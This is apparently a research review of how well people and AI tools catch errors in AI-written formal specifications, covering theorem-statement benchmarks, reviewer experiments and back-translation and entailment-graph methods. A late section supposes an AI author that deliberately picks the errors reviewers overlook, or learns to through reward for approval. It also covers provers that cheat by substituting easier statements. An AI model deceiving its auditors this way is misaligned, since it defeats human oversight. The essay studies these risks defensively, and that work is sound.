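When AI systems write specifications, people have to catch the wrong ones. Lean specialists who wrote and reviewed theorem statements by hand left mistakes in about a fifth of them. In the experiment closest to an audit of AI-written specifications, programmers recognised only half of the wrong ones. Neither group were domain experts checking a model of a physical system. Most of the other evidence records which errors were found, but not how many the readers missed.

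### Theorem statements that experts wrote by hand

Judging whether AI authors make the audit harder requires knowing how well it worked when people wrote the text. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) presents AnnalsChallenge, the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading mathematics journal, stated in Lean. The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months, then reviewed each one for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and departures from the paper. Most of the 50 were among the easiest in the journal to state.

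After this review, two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched every file for misformalizations. They found mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers. In another 7 papers, they found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. For instance, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because log 1 is 0, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2.

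The 11 faulty statements are 22 per cent of the total. The share of errors that the human reviewers missed is unknown, because nobody published a count of the errors they had already corrected. The same 11 could remain after a good review that corrected 99 errors or a useless one that corrected none.

By October 2026, AI provers had proved 40 of the corrected statements. Those 40 must be true, but a true statement can still be weaker than the theorem in the paper. The team knew of no further misformalizations found since the release.

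FormalConjectures is an open library of mathematical problems in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind. Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 statements in October 2026 and 511 corrections of misformalizations, about one for every seven statements. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since one correction may cover several statements, one statement may need several corrections, and some errors may remain.

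*Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts misformalizations into four kinds. A missing bracket can change how Lean parses a formula. An operation can mean something different in Lean from what the author expects. The author can misstate the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis, or the source itself can be wrong. A reader who knows the mathematics but not Lean's conventions could easily overlook the second kind. For example, in ordinary arithmetic, *n* − 1 is always less than *n*. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, so the claim is false for *n* = 0.

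miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that researchers have used since 2021 to compare AI provers, has the worst record. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal versions of more than half of the problems did not match. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, 16 of which had been impossible to prove. The formal version was easier than the informal one in 169 problems, and much easier in 81 of those. For example, a formal statement might cover only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

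Other researchers had reported some faults earlier, but many survived for up to four years in one of the field's standard benchmarks. One reason may be that the errors made provers look better. The prover Goedel-V2 solved 31 of 36 much-simplified problems in one half of the benchmark, but only 19 after Ospanov and colleagues restored their difficulty. Researchers are also more likely to notice an unprovable statement, because it wastes their time, than one that is too easy.

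### Proofs that settled an easier problem

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124. Early announcements said that a problem open for nearly thirty years had been solved.

The problem starts with a set of bases, all at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over the bases *d* is at least 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. Aristotle's version allowed 1, the zeroth power of every base. A harder version, which Erdős had published with three colleagues, excluded 1 and required the bases to have no common factor. Without that requirement, the bases could all be multiples of 3, and then every sum would also be a multiple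 of 3.

The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős posed the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, but nobody noticed this until Boris Alexeev tried Aristotle on the problem. Bloom added that it is unclear whether Erdős meant to allow 1.

So the formal statement matched one of Erdős's own wordings, and a reviewer who compared the two would have found no error. To find the problem, someone had to know the other paper or notice that the proof was too easy. The same could happen with the level crossing if the railway's requirements document says "when a train comes, the barrier must eventually close". G(train → F down) expresses that requirement correctly, and only someone who knows what a crossing is for would object.

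Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe similar cases from a later project, in which an AI system attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in FormalConjectures. The system settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously resolved only four of the problems. It settled two of the three parts of a fifth problem and only a variant of a sixth. The seventh depended on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. Mathematicians use several definitions of density because this share can keep fluctuating as one counts further. The system proved the claim under one definition and disproved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

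Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They took 50 statements from FormalConjectures, with Bloom choosing among the variants, and had an AI pipeline write the other 18. Bloom, who is highly qualified to do so, reviewed each of the 18 for faithfulness. The paper doesn't report how many errors he found, so it doesn't show how well the review worked.

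An early version of GPT-6 Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 of the conjectures and resolved none. This is some reassurance that Bloom did not overlook a mistake that made one of these statements trivial, because the model would probably have used it to resolve the statement. The attempts would not reveal a mistake that left a statement just as hard or made it harder.

### Reviews of AI-written statements

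Human reviewers find errors that automatic checks miss. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write specifications and programs for 3,037 short programming problems. Every one passed a set of test cases and a panel of AI judges. The researchers then reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21. They found one more error when they proved the 300 programs correct.

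The reviewers found 21 of the 22 problems known to be faulty. This probably overstates their catch rate, because when the same error appears in both the program and its specification, the proof can still succeed and the reviewers can miss the error too.

The review also caught errors that no proof could have revealed. Each problem had two postconditions, one written for clarity and one that a computer could run, and a proof could show only that they agreed. In nine of the 300 problems, both contained the same misunderstanding of the task, which a person noticed by rereading the original description. Experts later examined specifications written by the models that Wang, Yuan and colleagues had trained, and every error they found was a missing condition on the input.

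*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that a person caught after they had survived several rounds of checking by the AI that wrote them. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve. That works if the curve only falls from the rectangle's top corner, but this curve could also rise. The AI kept failing to prove the statements and responded by restructuring its proofs. The person constructed counterexamples and saw that the statements themselves were wrong.

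But groups of reviewers can also be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests how faithfully AI systems translate 227 textbook statements into Lean. Human judges voted on the output of two systems, and the majority accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

Any catch rate for human reviewers will also depend on what the experimenter counts as an error. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 labelled statements and accepted a formal statement only if it restated the text, apart from conversions that a reader can see at a glance. This changed 56 labels from "consistent" to "inconsistent" and none in the other direction. Some of those 56 statements may be harmless rewordings that an earlier judge had reasonably accepted. Others are plainly wrong, such as one that is false because it omits a condition on the domain.

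### An experiment with right and wrong postconditions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) describe the most direct test so far in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They paired each of 26 short Python functions with two AI-written postconditions, one right and one wrong. Each of 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged ten postconditions. The programmers saw each function's code and description and could assume that the code was correct.

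The programmers accepted 74 per cent of the correct postconditions and rejected 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases, and was the same whether or not they answered correctly. Neither general experience nor experience writing postconditions predicted accuracy.

To see what these rates would mean in practice, suppose that an AI writes 1,000 postconditions and 100 are wrong:

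| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right | 665 | 235 |
| 100 wrong | 51 | 49 |

The reviewer accepts 716 postconditions, of which 51, or 7 per cent, are wrong. Without review, 10 per cent would have been wrong. Five out of six rejections are false alarms, which take time to deal with. A professional audit should do better than a survey in which people spent about two minutes on each question, but the example shows that rejecting half of the wrong postconditions isn't enough if reviewers also reject many correct ones.

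Most programmers failed to reject a wrong postcondition for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it rejected it, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Each percentage is based on perhaps a dozen answers.

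The study's definition of "wrong" makes the result harder to apply to safety. A postcondition counted as wrong if it rejected at least one correct output, an error that a verifier would often expose. A postcondition that was too weak but rejected no correct output counted as right. The "right" postcondition for common elements, about which 92 per cent of the programmers gave the expected answer, accepts an empty list for any input, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Expert reviewers overlooked the same flaw in Lahiri's example.

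Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers to rate how completely each postcondition described the function. Among correct postconditions, those that could detect more deliberately introduced bugs received slightly higher ratings (correlation 0.18). Programmers thus had some sense of which specifications were weak, but far too little to rely on. In the level crossing, the late-barrier and missing-requirement errors both leave the specification weak in this way.

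Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. When they decided a postcondition was wrong, they usually worked through an example it handled incorrectly. But in most of these cases they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. In 12 of the 50 judgements they relied at least partly on intuition, and 7 of those 12 judgements were wrong.

### Studies that measured something else

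Several other studies asked people about AI-written specifications without testing whether they could find errors. In *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 students who had taken a course on the notation rated 70 pairs of C code and specification from 1 to 5 on how well the specification captured what the code was meant to do. Specifications from the new tool, SpecSyn, averaged 4.07, compared with 3.92 for those from an older tool, SpecGen, and 3.95 for reference specifications written by experts. The differences were not statistically significant.

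Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that people find their tool's specifications accurate. It may also show that the students couldn't tell complete specifications from incomplete ones. SpecGen's specifications covered only 60 per cent of the content of the experts' versions in the automatic tests, yet the students rated the two almost equally. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the students saw only 14 functions, all ones for which every tool had produced output.

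In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared how people and AI judges detect errors in AI-written specifications. AI models translated questions like "What happens to profit if marketing spend rises by 15 per cent?" into short specifications with named fields, such as the goal and the data to include. Three people marked which specifications contained errors. AI judges agreed with the human majority on about 64 per cent of cases and reported errors more often than people did.

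This comparison used the human majority as the standard, so the study cannot show how often the majority was wrong, though its earlier stages give some indication. Two people independently wrote down what each of 405 questions meant and at first disagreed on 179, mostly because the questions were ambiguous. In a separate step, people and AI models sorted the questions into types and disagreed on 119. A review found that the AI had been more accurate in 17 of these. Gathani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether ordinary users can read and correct the specifications.

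*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports a trial in which seven students wrote specifications in Dafny, with and without AI help. The trial measured their success and speed in writing specifications but did not measure how well they audited them.

No known trial has had domain experts search AI-written specifications or world models for planted errors. The Catala study had law students read human-written code containing a planted error. Kaufman and colleagues used real AI mistakes rather than planted ones, but their material was functions of a few lines, written for a benchmark. We can therefore only infer whether, for example, a signalling engineer would catch errors in an AI's model of a railway.

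### More text to check, and fewer signs of trouble

The first argument that AI authorship undermines the audit is the volume of specifications to review. Wang, Yuan and colleagues produced 3,037 specifications and reviewed only a tenth of them by hand. At the pace of the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, one person would need about 113 hours to read all 3,037 once, and might still accept half of the wrong ones. If a railway asks an AI for a separate specification of each of its 500 crossings, its engineers must likewise choose between reviewing a few thoroughly and looking quickly at all of them.

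The opposing argument is that the statements are still far shorter than the proofs. In the example from OpenAI's mathematical results, the proof is 379 times as long as the statement. Good design can shorten the statements further. Lahiri argues that a single class invariant, a condition that a software object must satisfy before and after every operation, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. Similarly, the railway could have one specification for all its crossings and a short table of facts for each. The AI would then write less, and the engineers could read it properly.

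This answer is convincing for specifications that share a structure, but it helps less with world models, because each crossing may have its own sensors, sight lines and trains. Short statements can also be slow to check. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes AI-assisted formalization of economics papers, presents a screen showing each original theorem beside its Lean version. Comparing the two is still the project's main bottleneck, and mistakes at this step have been the most common problem. One example is a Lean statement that assumes something it was supposed to prove.

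AI-written text can look finished when it is wrong. Gathani and colleagues also had AI models build interactive charts from users' questions, without a specification. One question asked how far two kinds of advertising would have to increase for sales to pass $950,000. GPT-5 built a working tool with sliders and a chart, but the tool wrongly showed the target as out of reach. The program had searched too narrow a range and ignored part of the question when training its model, and neither mistake was visible on the screen.

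But human authors also write plausible errors. Specialists missed the mistakes in AnnalsChallenge, and the wrong constant in Cryspen's cryptographic specification was public for eighteen months. Nobody has tested whether reviewers miss AI errors more often than equally serious human ones. The charts also support using formal specifications, because when the AI wrote a specification first, its misunderstandings appeared as wrong values in named fields, which a reader could find without reading the program. The misunderstandings were no rarer, however, and only 52 per cent of these specifications were right at the first attempt.

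### Deference and lost understanding

Reviewers may also give an AI too much credit. Kaufman and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for their results; another is that refuting a condition is harder than confirming it. Their experiment can't separate the two because an AI wrote every postcondition. People also tended to accept bad specifications in the first study of signal temporal logic, where AI authorship played no part, so deference to AI may not be needed to explain the pattern. A test would give two groups the same specifications and tell only one group that an AI wrote them. Knowing this might make some reviewers more suspicious.

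There is better evidence that AI-written explanations can mislead. Some postconditions in the experiment came with an AI-written comment in English. Accurate comments brought no significant improvement. When comments left out part of the condition, people were less accurate than with accurate comments and more confident than with no comment. An auditor who reads the summary "the barrier closes for every train" beside G(train → F down) might be worse off than one who works out the formula alone.

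Another objection is that people discover ambiguities by writing the formalization themselves. The engineers who modelled Hybrid Level 3 noticed some of its ambiguities while translating the rules, and the lawyers and programmers who wrote Catala found ambiguities in tax law the same way. Browning and colleagues found that mathematicians often leave conventions unstated, such as which of several definitions of "solution" a theorem uses, and had to ask some authors what they meant. If an AI writes the formalization, it may resolve an ambiguity without reporting it, and the reviewer may never learn that there was a choice.

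People who write a formalization themselves can still miss its mistakes. The AnnalsChallenge team spent ten months writing, and mistakes remained in 11 papers. An author who has misread a source is likely to misread it again when checking, and a second person may see the text more clearly. In the *AI4SLT* project, the person who built counterexamples had to think through what each statement claimed, and so gained some of the understanding that comes from writing. This work takes time, which offsets part of the time saved by having an AI write the text.

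### An author that works against the reader

All the evidence so far concerns honest mistakes. An AI that wanted a weak specification to pass could choose the errors that people are least likely to notice. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers rejected one wrong postcondition 82 per cent of the time and another only 10 per cent. An AI that knew this would use the second kind, and the average of 49 per cent would then be a poor guide to how often reviewers would catch the error. At the level crossing, it would leave out the rule that the barrier must rise, or write "eventually" where the requirement sets a deadline, rather than use a wrong constant, which an engineer might check against a manual.

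This could happen without the AI intending it. If developers train a model to produce specifications that human reviewers approve, the training rewards errors that reviewers overlook as well as correct specifications. None of these studies looked for this effect, and none tested reviewers against an author trying to deceive them.

People can protect a statement they already trust. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a checker designed to withstand provers that cheat. It accepts a proof only if the theorem is identical to the trusted version and every definition it depends on is unchanged. A prover therefore can't substitute an easier problem or redefine a word to make the claim trivial. A railway could do the same by fixing the meanings of *train* and *down* before an AI starts work on the controller.

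Comparator takes the trusted statement as given, so it doesn't protect against a misformalization if the AI that wrote the proof also wrote the statement. Having a separate system write the statement helps only where the two systems don't share a misreading, and an engineer who approves the statement still has to notice what both left out.

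## AI assistance in the audit

AI models can also help people check formal texts. They can translate a formula into plain English, compare it with other versions, or find a case for a person to decide. But an AI auditor can miss a wrong statement or dispute a right one. A false objection wastes a reviewer's time and may prompt someone to change a text that was already correct.

### Back-translation

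*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to check whether a formal text matches its requirement. The translator sees only the formal text and describes it in English. The judge sees only that description and the requirement, and decides whether they guarantee the same thing. Asking one model to compare the requirement and the formal text directly would be simpler, but a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to read the formal text as a specification of sorting, and may overlook what is missing.

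One of their examples is a function that should remove the front element of an array *a* and return the result, *c*. Its postcondition in Dafny is

a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]

The left side means the elements from position 0 up to, but not including, the last one. For the array [5, 6, 7], the postcondition therefore requires [5, 6], although the right answer is [6, 7]. A program that removes the last element passes verification. The translator described *c* as containing all the elements except the last, and the judge flagged the conflict with the requirement to remove the first. A person can follow this without knowing Dafny, but still has to decide whether the postcondition or the requirement is wrong.

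For the late-barrier error, a translator might write "whenever a train is on the crossing, the barrier is closed then or at some later time", which clearly differs from the requirement. Back-translation would reveal the missing-requirement error only if the requirements document mentions reopening the road. It would not reveal the false-timing error, because both texts would give 30 seconds.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. About a third of the pairs contained a harmless rewrite, such as two conditions merged into one, so a model could not score well just by detecting edits. They mainly compared claimcheck with an informed single call, in which one model received both texts and the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as claimcheck's judge.

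The score was the average of two rates, the share of faithful texts accepted and the share of unfaithful ones disputed. Claimcheck scored between 88 and 93 per cent, which was 4.2 to 6.0 points above the informed call. The average hides a difference that matters for safety. The following error rates, partly worked out from the reported averages, are for the two languages with the most varied errors:

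| | Faithful texts disputed | Unfaithful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, informed single call | 29.5% | 4.1% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Dafny, informed single call | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 8.3% | 5.5% |

In Dafny, claimcheck raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer wrong statements than the single call. In Lean, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed almost three times as many wrong statements. If an AI wrote 1,000 Lean statements and 100 were wrong, claimcheck would flag about 200 for a person to examine and miss 12 wrong ones, at these rates. The single call would flag about 360 and miss four. A railway might reasonably prefer the single call because it misses fewer errors. Across the four languages, claimcheck disputed between 8 and 22 per cent of the faithful texts.

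Restricting what each model saw improved the average score. When the judge also saw the formal text, the average score fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge disputed faithful texts more often. When the translator saw the requirement, the average score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points and the share of wrong texts caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This would be expected if the translator had begun to repeat the requirement instead of describing the formula.

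The advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It scored 92 to 96 per cent both with claimcheck and in an informed single call, and the two methods were always within a point of each other. A weaker judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained as much as 27 points from claimcheck. These tests used only the version in which the judge also sees the formal text, so the better version might still help a strong model. But on Lean, Gemini scored 95.6 per cent in a single call, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.9 per cent using the better version of claimcheck. Choosing a stronger model may therefore help more than adding a translation step.

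Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison from the Mathesis project, in which back-translation did worse than reading both texts directly, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. That test used an older model, but it was run on statements written by AI, whereas most of the errors in the claimcheck benchmark came from mechanical edits to correct texts.

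A translation can also lose the detail that matters. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that translates a Java assertion back into natural language and has a model score how well its clauses match the original. One assertion about inserting an element into a list got a perfect score. Its back-translation, in which the element at the chosen position "equals the inserted element", was correct but omitted that the Java comparison crashes if the inserted element is null. Automated testing found this case. Monty can then show the user the one case on which two candidate assertions differ and ask whether it should be allowed, though in the experiments a program with access to the right answer replaced the user.

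For 416 ordinary assertions, 92 to 93 per cent of the results Monty returned were correct, depending on the model. For 66 deliberately wrong or misleading assertions, where the correct result was a formula that the code violates, the figures were 61 and 23 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write assertions that look valid. Auditors should be wary of this, because an audit needs to correctly state the requirements that the code breaks.

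### Comparing separately written formalizations

AI can also formalize the same requirement several times, and a solver can then search for a situation that some of the formulas allow and others rule out, like the trace that separated the two candidates for the late-barrier error. A person then decides whether the requirement allows that situation. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent, but they may all contain the same mistake.

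*Round-trip verification* also uses the same test. Amster and colleagues report that Daneshvar Amrollahi, Jerry Lopez and Clark Barrett (2026) formalize a statute, translate the formula back into English, and formalize that English again. A solver checks whether the two formulas agree. If they don't, a model identifies the faulty step so that the system can repair it.

This check catches a translation that changes the meaning, but it can miss a misreading that is repeated in both directions. If the first formula for the crossing is mistakenly G(train → F down), an accurate English translation says "then or at some later time", and formalizing that phrase gives the same formula again, so the solver reports that the two agree. Someone still has to compare the English version with the original requirement.

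When candidates disagree, a system could choose the reading that most of them share. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using a rule from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The rule requires all methods (kinds of request that the service accepts) in a "stage" of the API Gateway service to have logging enabled. Let M mean "the stage has at least one method" and L mean "every method has logging enabled". Of ten AI-written candidates, four meant M → L, three meant M ∧ L, and three had other meanings.

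The right reading is M ∧ L, because AWS counts a stage without logging as a violation. A majority vote instead picks M → L, which accepts any stage with no methods, just as the crossing's safety property holds if no train ever comes.

### Entailment graphs

Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the candidates from strong to weak in an *entailment graph*, where an arrow runs from formula *u* to formula *v* if *u* implies *v* but *v* does not imply *u*. A solver computes the arrows, so the AI does not have to judge which formula is stronger.

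Suppose *u* is known to be strict enough to guarantee the requirement. The weaker formula *v* allows everything that *u* allows and some extra cases:

v = u ∨ (v ∧ ¬u)

So *v* is also strict enough if the extra cases, v ∧ ¬u, all meet the requirement. The AI only has to judge those cases. If they all pass, the search moves to *v* and continues from there. If not, it stays at *u*.

In the crossing example, *u* could be G(train → down) and *v* the late-barrier formula, G(train → F down). In the extra cases, a train is on the crossing while the barrier is open, and the barrier closes later. It is much easier for a model to judge whether these cases satisfy "the barrier is down whenever a train is on the crossing" than to judge whether G(train → F down) is a good formalization.

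A search in the opposite direction looks for the strongest formula that the requirement guarantees. If the two searches produce different formulas, the cases where the formulas disagree show what is still ambiguous. For the logging rule, the difference is ¬M, so a person must decide whether a stage with no methods complies. Another rule requires two independent layers of authentication for a payment service, and a person must decide whether the second layer has to be a signed token or an approved network address, or can be any independent layer.

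Acar and Goldweber formalized 64 AWS properties. In 44 cases all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert judged the formula that each method selected:

| Method | Matches the expert's choice | Safe but too strict | Too weak | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| AI picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| AI judges each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
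| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether formulas were strict enough, so the improvement came from asking about the differences. This strongly supports asking small questions, although 20 cases are too few to show that the method is always safe.

In a larger test of 152 statements, an AI reviewer flagged 13 selections, and a manual check found that none of the 13 was strict enough. For three of them, the AI had wrongly accepted some extra cases. For the other ten, no candidate was strict enough, but the program treats the strongest candidates as strict enough without checking. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as if the tool had declined to answer and report that at least 149 of 152 selections were safe. Nobody inspected the unflagged selections, so 149 is actually the maximum on that count, and it falls to 139 if the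 ten count as failures.

A proof checked in Lean shows that the method never selects a formula that is too weak, provided the AI never accepts extra cases that break the requirement. In the study of 20 properties, the AI accepted a step in 30 answers. A solver could settle 23 of them, and one was wrong, but the error did not affect the final selection.

### Judging traces instead of formulas

NeuroSTAR has models judge individual sequences of events. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, use it to translate English into temporal logic for finite sequences. It works in a loop:

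1. Two models, each run at two settings, write four candidate formulas.
2. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.
3. By comparing the automata, the program finds traces that only one candidate accepts, or that one rejects and another accepts.
4. A model judges whether the requirement allows each trace.
5. The four writers receive these judgements and revise their formulas.

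The loop ends when the candidates are equivalent or close enough, or after a set number of rounds. On two benchmarks from which Saha and colleagues had removed ambiguous requirements, NeuroSTAR got 96.4 and 100 per cent of the formulas right, compared with 93.4 and 97.4 per cent for ordinary prompting. On one benchmark that still contained ambiguities, it got 75.8 per cent right, slightly worse than the 76.5 per cent for ordinary prompting. Saha and colleagues do not give an error rate for the model that judges the traces.

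The researchers also applied NeuroSTAR to 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. The four initial formulas were all equivalent for only a quarter of the sections. After several rounds, the candidates converged for 107 sections, but for one of these the resulting formula is always true and so forbids nothing. For each of the other 106, the researchers themselves checked one short trace that the formula forbids, and counted it as a violation only if they were sure. They agreed that 89 of these traces (84 per cent) broke the law.

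This check can show that a formula forbids something legal, but it cannot show that a formula is too weak. The paper's own main example has that problem. When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on, drivers must pull over as quickly as conditions permit and stay there until it has passed. NeuroSTAR's formula expresses the first part with F, "eventually". Consider this trace:

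| Moment | Emergency vehicle | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaching | keeps driving |
| 2 | has passed | keeps driving |
| 3 | has passed | stops at the roadside |

The driver ignored the emergency vehicle, but the formula accepts the trace because the driver stopped eventually. This is the late-barrier error in a formalization of a real statute. Saha and colleagues list the use of F here as one of the formula's strengths. The shortest trace that the formula forbids is a single moment in which the emergency vehicle approaches and the driver has not pulled over. Someone who checked only that trace could reasonably approve the formula.

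People also have to check the vocabulary. An AI wrote the list of 352 terms for the driving law, and some terms leave the difficult part undefined. A section that defines aggressive driving through several offences, including speeding and following too closely, became "always not aggressive driving". That formula is easy to approve, but its meaning depends on how somebody later defines the term.

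### Auditing tools in the Safeguarded AI programme

The auditing tools that Ammann wants the Safeguarded AI programme to develop would point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. At the crossing, such a tool might show a train arriving after 20 seconds, or prompt the auditor to consider what happens if the sensor misses a train. Ammann also wants tools that help people state what they want, direct their attention to the decisions that most need it, and check a model against observations while the system runs.

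These are goals for research, and the published tools are still at an early stage. HASH, the company that leads this part of the programme, makes Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. HASH also makes Brunch, in which an AI interviews the user and turns a rough idea into a structured specification, including requirements and acceptance criteria. In its documentation, HASH describes Brunch as immature and does not yet recommend using it. An interview like this might prompt a railway engineer to mention that the barrier must rise again, but it helps with writing a specification rather than auditing one.

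HASH is also designing UHURA, an interface for the wider programme. In an interview published as ARIA's *HASH* (2026), founder Dei Vilkinsons says that a supply chain may appear to have 10 steps but actually have 50 steps and 20 branches, and that different users need different amounts of detail. The company was running pilots in biopharmaceutical supply chains and found that much of the important knowledge was in experts' heads rather than in company data. HASH's and ARIA's accounts of the design problems and pilots include no test of whether users find more errors with the tools.

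### Shared blind spots

An AI auditor is much less useful if it misreads the same things as the AI author. Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 10 per cent of errors. The share that both miss is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If B misses half of the errors that A misses, it is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. If they miss exactly the same errors, it is 10 per cent, and the second review adds nothing. Testing each reviewer separately gives 10 per cent in all three cases, so it can't show which one applies.

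An AI auditor's benchmark score may not show how well it will audit the text it is given. Fixed rules, such as negating a statement or changing a constant, produced most of the errors in claimcheck. A model may catch nearly all of these and still overlook a mistake it would have made itself.

Independent authors often make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made very similar errors even when they came from different companies. These results give little reason to assume that two strong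 models will fail independently, although the questions were not about specifications.

Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. Acar and Goldweber's AI gave the same answer all five times in 86 per cent of checks, but they regard this consistency as weak evidence that the answers were right. In the larger test, one model wrote the candidates, judged the extra cases and reviewed the selections, so it could repeat a misreading at every stage.

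One reply is to use different models. This is sensible, but there is little evidence that it helps. When Gemini was claimcheck's judge, replacing a Claude translator with Gemini changed the scores by at most 1.1 points. That test is inconclusive because neither model had written the errors. A better test would have each model audit its own specifications and the other's.

Blind roles have stronger evidence behind them, since claimcheck caught fewer errors when the translator saw the requirement. They stop a model from copying the expected answer, but not from misunderstanding the notation. If the author and the translator both misread a[0..a.Length - 1] as leaving out the first element, the back-translation would match the requirement and the judge would accept an incorrect specification.

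A solver or a test run does not share a language model's misreadings. Amster and colleagues cite a finding from *Verus-SpecGym* that an AI judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications caught by running them on test cases. But a solver needs another formal text to compare the specification with, and a test needs a correct answer. If an AI supplies either, it may repeat its misreading there.

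People can supply some of the missing independence. In AnnalsChallenge, AI found errors that experts had missed, and in *AI4SLT*, a person found errors that the AI had missed, so people and AI seem to miss partly different errors. Yet most of these methods send people the cases on which candidates or models disagree. An entailment graph, for example, produces no questions for people about the 44 AWS properties on which all the candidates agreed.

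Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the statements that no tool has flagged. Errors could remain even if reviewers find none in the sample. If 6 per cent of the unflagged statements were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.94⁵⁰), and reviewers may miss some errors in the statements they read.
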